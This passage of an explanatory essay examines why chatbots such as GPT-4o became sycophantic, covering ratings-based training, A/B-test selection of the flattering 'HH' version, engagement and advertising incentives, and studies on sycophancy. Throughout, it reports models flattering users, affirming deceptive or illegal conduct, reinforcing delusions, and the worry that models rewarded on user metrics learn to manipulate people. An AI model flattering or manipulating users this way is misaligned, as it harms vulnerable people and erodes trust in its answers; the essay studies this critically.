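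If the standard is what users want in the moment, there is a strong case that GPT-4o was well aligned, since users held a vigil for it, which is rare for a product. The case is weaker for the April update, which did well in A/B testing but, according to Goldman, led users to flood social media with complaints.

The user's longer-term good is the hardest standard to apply, and probably the most important. The survey covered people who loved the model, and the lawsuits come from people who say it ruined lives, so neither shows the overall balance of benefit and harm. Both could be accurate, since a model with hundreds of millions of users might help most of them a little and hurt a few very badly. Under the Spec, the model should point out when a conversation seems to conflict with the user's long-term goals, then respect the user's decision. That is sensible for most adults but gives poor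 protection to someone losing touch with reality.

Roon could have meant that GPT-4o was "insufficiently aligned" with OpenAI's intent or with users' longer-term good. He probably didn't mean users' immediate wishes, because his inbox was full of people who wanted GPT-4o back. He also can't have meant only the April update, which OpenAI had withdrawn six months earlier. His fear of the "long tail" of conversations is consistent with worry about lasting harm to a minority of users, but as an OpenAI researcher, he might just as easily have been judging the model against the company's own Spec. Wu quotes the same sentence and notes that roon has since deleted the post, but does not say which standard roon meant.

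## Whether training for approval and engagement makes chatbots flatter

OpenAI blamed the April flattery largely on how it trained the model, particularly on its use of users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. User approval also influenced which version the company chose to release. A developer that stopped training on ratings could still release a flattering model if it chose between versions by how much people liked them.

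Training on ratings changes the model directly, making whatever well-rated answers have in common more frequent, including things nobody meant to reward. In a story that circulated on X around the time of the rollback, a GPT model stopped speaking Croatian because Croatian users gave more thumbs-downs than other people. The story is secondhand, but it shows how training can discourage a model from using a language when users only meant to rate its answers.

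Choosing a release by A/B test leaves the model's training alone and only decides which version everyone gets.

### How an A/B test can select flattery

The AI researcher Daniel Paleka argued in late 2025 that such tests can favor flattery even if flattery isn't part of any reward signal. The products change often. In October 2025 he counted five announced updates that affected his own use of ChatGPT, and 92 changes to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. A change meant to fix one behavior often disturbs others, because even one new line in a system prompt affects how the model handles every request. Companies therefore try changes on a sample of users and keep those that improve their metrics.

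Paleka thought the main metrics were probably whether users stay and how much they use the product, because helpfulness is harder to measure and affects revenue less directly. Making a model more helpful also keeps users, but it is harder than making one that doesn't correct their misconceptions, ends each answer with an offer to do more, or rarely admits ignorance, so that they don't try a competitor. An update that happens to have one of these effects is more likely to pass the test. The developers may have been working on something else, and may never learn why the metrics rose.

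A small bias toward flattery in A/B tests is enough to make a model more flattering over many updates. For example, a company might test 100 updates, half of which make its model one point more flattering on some scale and half one point less. If it released them all, the effects would cancel out. But if flattery helps retention slightly, 60 percent of the more flattering updates might pass the A/B test and only 40 percent of the others. The company would then release 30 updates that add a point and 20 that remove one, making the model 10 points more flattering.

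Paleka compared this to evolution, with updates as the mutations. He also pointed out that it is weak, because each test yields only one bit of information, whether to keep or drop the update. With five candidates instead of 100, the expected drift in the example is half a point. Training on ratings uses far more feedback and can change a model much faster. Paleka did not think A/B testing had shaped models much so far, but he took OpenAI's September 2025 purchase of Statsig, an A/B testing company, as a sign that this might change.

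His estimate may be too low for tests that compare several versions at once. If one version is already very flattering, a company can make its chatbot more flattering by choosing that version in a single test.

### Version HH

OpenAI appears to have made such a choice in April 2025. The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for its report on the decision, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). Engineers had built many versions of the GPT-4o update and narrowed them to a handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. In A/B tests, a version that staff came to call HH stood out. Four employees said that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

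Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH did too much to keep conversations going and validated users too lavishly, but OpenAI released it anyway.

The daily return rate is the sort of metric Paleka suspected, whereas OpenAI had mentioned only "usage patterns". OpenAI also wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing, but three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss it. Both statements could be literally true if the discussion never reached the formal test results. Still, the testers' unease seems to have been more specific than OpenAI acknowledged, which makes the decision to launch harder to excuse.

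The case of HH doesn't show whether training on thumbs data or selection by A/B test contributed more to flattery, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs data before the A/B test favored it. The teams that later analyzed HH concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked.

GG, the late-March version that OpenAI went back to, is more informative. Altman's complaint that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying" covered both GG and HH. If OpenAI first used thumbs data as a reward signal in April, as its May account implies, something else had made GG flattering. Possible causes include earlier A/B tests, feedback from paid raters and a deliberate attempt to give the model a warmer personality.

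### Whether the pressure is built in

Emmett Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive in 2023, objected to any reward that comes from users. A model under strong reinforcement learning tends to find shortcuts to its reward. If the reward is for solving math problems, the shortcut is a wrong answer that passes the check, which Shear found tolerable. If the reward comes from user metrics, he wrote, the model "will TRY TO HACK OUR MINDS". Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, also thought any use of thumbs-up data was risky.

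Shear is right that the two kinds of shortcut differ, because a developer can fix a faulty math test but not people's fondness for praise. His advice is hard to follow completely, though. A condolence letter has no answer key, so someone has to judge it, and paid raters like agreeable answers too. Raters do have one advantage over users, since they are usually judging answers about other people's work rather than their own.

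Herbie Bradley, an AI researcher, argued more broadly that any process that optimizes an assistant for the average person's preferences will tend toward sycophancy. He thought that most people prefer a flattering model "as long as it is not too obvious", and that competition would push companies toward flattery they could plausibly deny. For the same reason, he considered chatbot arenas a terrible target for developers. In these public rankings, people vote for whichever of two anonymous answers they prefer. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, similarly called the episode "far from just being a training methodology problem".

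The software engineer Sean Goedecke, in *Sycophancy is the first LLM "dark pattern"*, compared flattery to the tricks websites use to make people act against their wishes, such as letting them subscribe with one click but requiring a phone call to cancel. He suspected that users had rebelled in April only because the flattery was clumsy, and that subtler flattery would have kept them using the chatbot. He also worried about a vicious circle in which a chatbot persuades someone that they are a genius, nobody reads the blog post they publish, and they return to the chatbot for comfort.

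Some readers objected that a dark pattern has to be deliberate and that sycophancy is an accident of training. Goedecke replied that a broken unsubscribe button traps the customer whether or not anyone meant to break it. He also thought the flattery was largely deliberate, because it helped with benchmarks and user retention.

The unsubscribe button is a good answer on harm, but the charge of intent is harder to support. The Times described people who overrode colleagues' doubts because they wanted users to return every day, which is reckless but not a plan to flatter. Goedecke's best evidence is a post by Mikhail Parakhin about an early version of chatbot memory. The profiles it wrote of users ("Has narcissistic tendencies") offended them so much that the developers hid the profiles, and Parakhin said this was the reason for the "extreme sycophancy RLHF". But Parakhin had run Bing at Microsoft,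 so he may not have been describing what OpenAI did to GPT-4o.

### What OpenAI gains from engagement

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told the podcaster Lenny Rachitsky in August 2025 that OpenAI's business model "does not incentivize maximizing engagement or time spent in the product" (*Nick Turley*). He therefore considered flattery a bug and not part of the design. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published that week, similarly said that the company cared more about whether people had done what they came for than about time spent or clicks, and that less time in ChatGPT was often a sign it had worked. The company also introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions.

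A subscriber pays OpenAI the same for ten minutes of use a month as for ten hours, though the ten hours cost the company more in computing. A company that only wanted to maximize the time people spend with its chatbot would not charge a flat fee.

But a subscription business needs people to renew, and those who have formed a daily habit are probably more likely to. In the same post, OpenAI said it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". HH did well on daily returns, so OpenAI would have had a reason to prefer it even if Turley is right about time spent.

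People also return to things that are bad for them. In 2024 researchers from OpenAI and MIT surveyed over 4,000 ChatGPT users and recruited 981 people to use the chatbot every day for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the heaviest users had, on average, the worst mental and social outcomes. This shows that frequent use is a poor measure of how much good a product is doing, though it doesn't show that ChatGPT harmed these users, since lonely people may simply use a chatbot more.

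A/B tests are especially bad at detecting rare harms. After releasing GPT-5, OpenAI estimated that 0.07 percent of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, a test with 10,000 users would include about seven such people. If a flattering model reinforced their delusions and they came back every day, their use would count as a success in the test.

OpenAI kept setting usage targets. In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling employees that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we’ve ever seen" and that the new, safer ChatGPT was not connecting with users. A linked memo included a goal of raising daily active users by 5 percent by the end of the year. A company can reach such a goal without flattering users, but making a chatbot warmer is an obvious thing to try when users have just complained that a less validating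 model is cold.

### Advertising

Turley's argument became weaker in February 2026, when OpenAI started testing ads in ChatGPT. More conversations give the company more places to show ads, so it can now make money from the time people spend in ChatGPT.

Zoë Hitzig, a researcher, resigned from OpenAI that week and explained why in a New York Times essay, which DT Next reprinted as *OpenAI is making the mistakes Facebook made. I quit*. OpenAI had promised to label ads clearly, put them at the bottom of answers and not let them influence what ChatGPT writes. She expected the first ads to follow those rules but feared that later ones would not, because the company was creating "strong incentives to override its own rules".

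Those promises protect users from biased recommendations, but they don't limit how much the model may prolong conversations. Hitzig mentioned another principle that does apply, against optimizing engagement solely to generate more ad revenue. As she worded it, the rule would still allow OpenAI to optimize engagement if it had other reasons as well. She also wrote that OpenAI reportedly already optimized for daily active users, "likely" by making the model more flattering. She was relying on published reports, so her statement should not count as insider confirmation.

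OpenAI's ad business has grown quickly. Its *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (August 31, 2026) put ad revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion. By October 21, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, ads were available in 89 countries, and ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users. Spread over those users, $1 billion is about 83 cents per person per year, which is not yet much of a reason to redesign a model's personality, but the incentive will grow with the revenue. Ads can't explain the flattery of April 2025, which came ten months before the first ads.

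### Whether people reward flattery

Both mechanisms depend on people preferring flattery. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested whether people do prefer it and how it affects their judgment.

The researchers first compared 11 models with human advisers. On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often, even when the users described deception or illegal behavior. The researchers also used posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The models supported the person posting in 51 percent of the cases where the human consensus did not.

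The researchers then ran experiments in which people consulted an AI about interpersonal conflicts. A single exchange with a sycophantic model left participants more convinced that they were right and less willing to take responsibility or repair the relationship. They still trusted and preferred the sycophantic models.

The experiments are good evidence that flattery changes people's judgment and that people like it, at least over a short exchange. A reward based on their ratings, or an A/B test of which answer they prefer, would therefore favor flattery. The experiments don't show how much of the flattery in any particular product came from either one. Because the 11 models came from several companies, no single company's business model can explain all of it.

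Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reported sycophancy in 9 percent of conversations in which people asked for personal guidance. The rate was much higher in conversations about spirituality (38 percent) and relationships (25 percent), according to figures Willison quoted in May.

Claude's 9 percent doesn't show that it is more honest than the models Cheng and colleagues tested, because the Reddit cases were ones in which agreeing with the user was probably wrong. The differences between subjects are more useful, because they show that a test covering only a typical mix of subjects could miss the worst of the problem. One plausible explanation for them is that claims about spirituality are hard to check and contradicting them can seem rude, but the percentages alone can't confirm this. Anthropic says it will never run ads on Claude, so a chatbot can evidently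 flatter people without being funded by ads.

### How much RLHF adds

For years before the April update, researchers had been arguing about whether human feedback causes sycophancy. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) tested models by giving them a short biography of a user, including the user's views, and then asking a question on which people disagree. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, matched the user's view more than 90 percent of the time on questions about philosophy and language research. Larger models were more sycophantic, but the amount of RLHF made little difference, and models with no RLHF were about as sycophantic. People who write to each other online often hold the same opinions, so a model could learn to agree with users from ordinary text.

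Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found more evidence that human feedback contributes to sycophancy. The five AI assistants they tested were easily swayed, gave biased feedback and repeated users' mistakes, according to the summary in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*. The researchers also examined the human judgments that developers use for RLHF, and found that agreement with the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. But the model they tracked through reinforcement learning was sycophantic from the start, and only some kinds of sycophancy increased during training.

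These results are consistent if RLHF is one of several sources of flattery. Training on raters' preferences rewards flattery, but a model may already flatter before anyone rates its answers. Newer models can also learn it from the many conversations with older chatbots that are now on the web. Further reinforcement learning may then add little, because the model already flatters about as much as the reward favors. In that case, comparing the model before and after RLHF would make RLHF look harmless, even though it had produced the flattery in the older chatbots. Supervised fine-tuning complicates the comparison further, because raters' tastes can also influence which answers developers choose as examples.

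Memory can make chatbots more agreeable after training is over. MIT EECS's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* describes tests of models using two weeks of conversations from 38 people. Access to a user's history often made the models more agreeable, but they mirrored the user's views more only when they could infer those views accurately. Bradley had hoped that assistants with lasting memory might serve people's considered wishes better than their passing ones. That may still happen, but these results are evidence against it.

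Developers can also reduce flattery without changing how they make money. Turley said that OpenAI now measures sycophancy for every release and that GPT-5 was less sycophantic. The Times described GPT-5 as less validating and more likely to push back against delusional thinking. In October 2025, Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. Within weeks of GPT-5's release, many users complained that it was cold. OpenAI later let users choose a personality for ChatGPT, including a "friendly" one.
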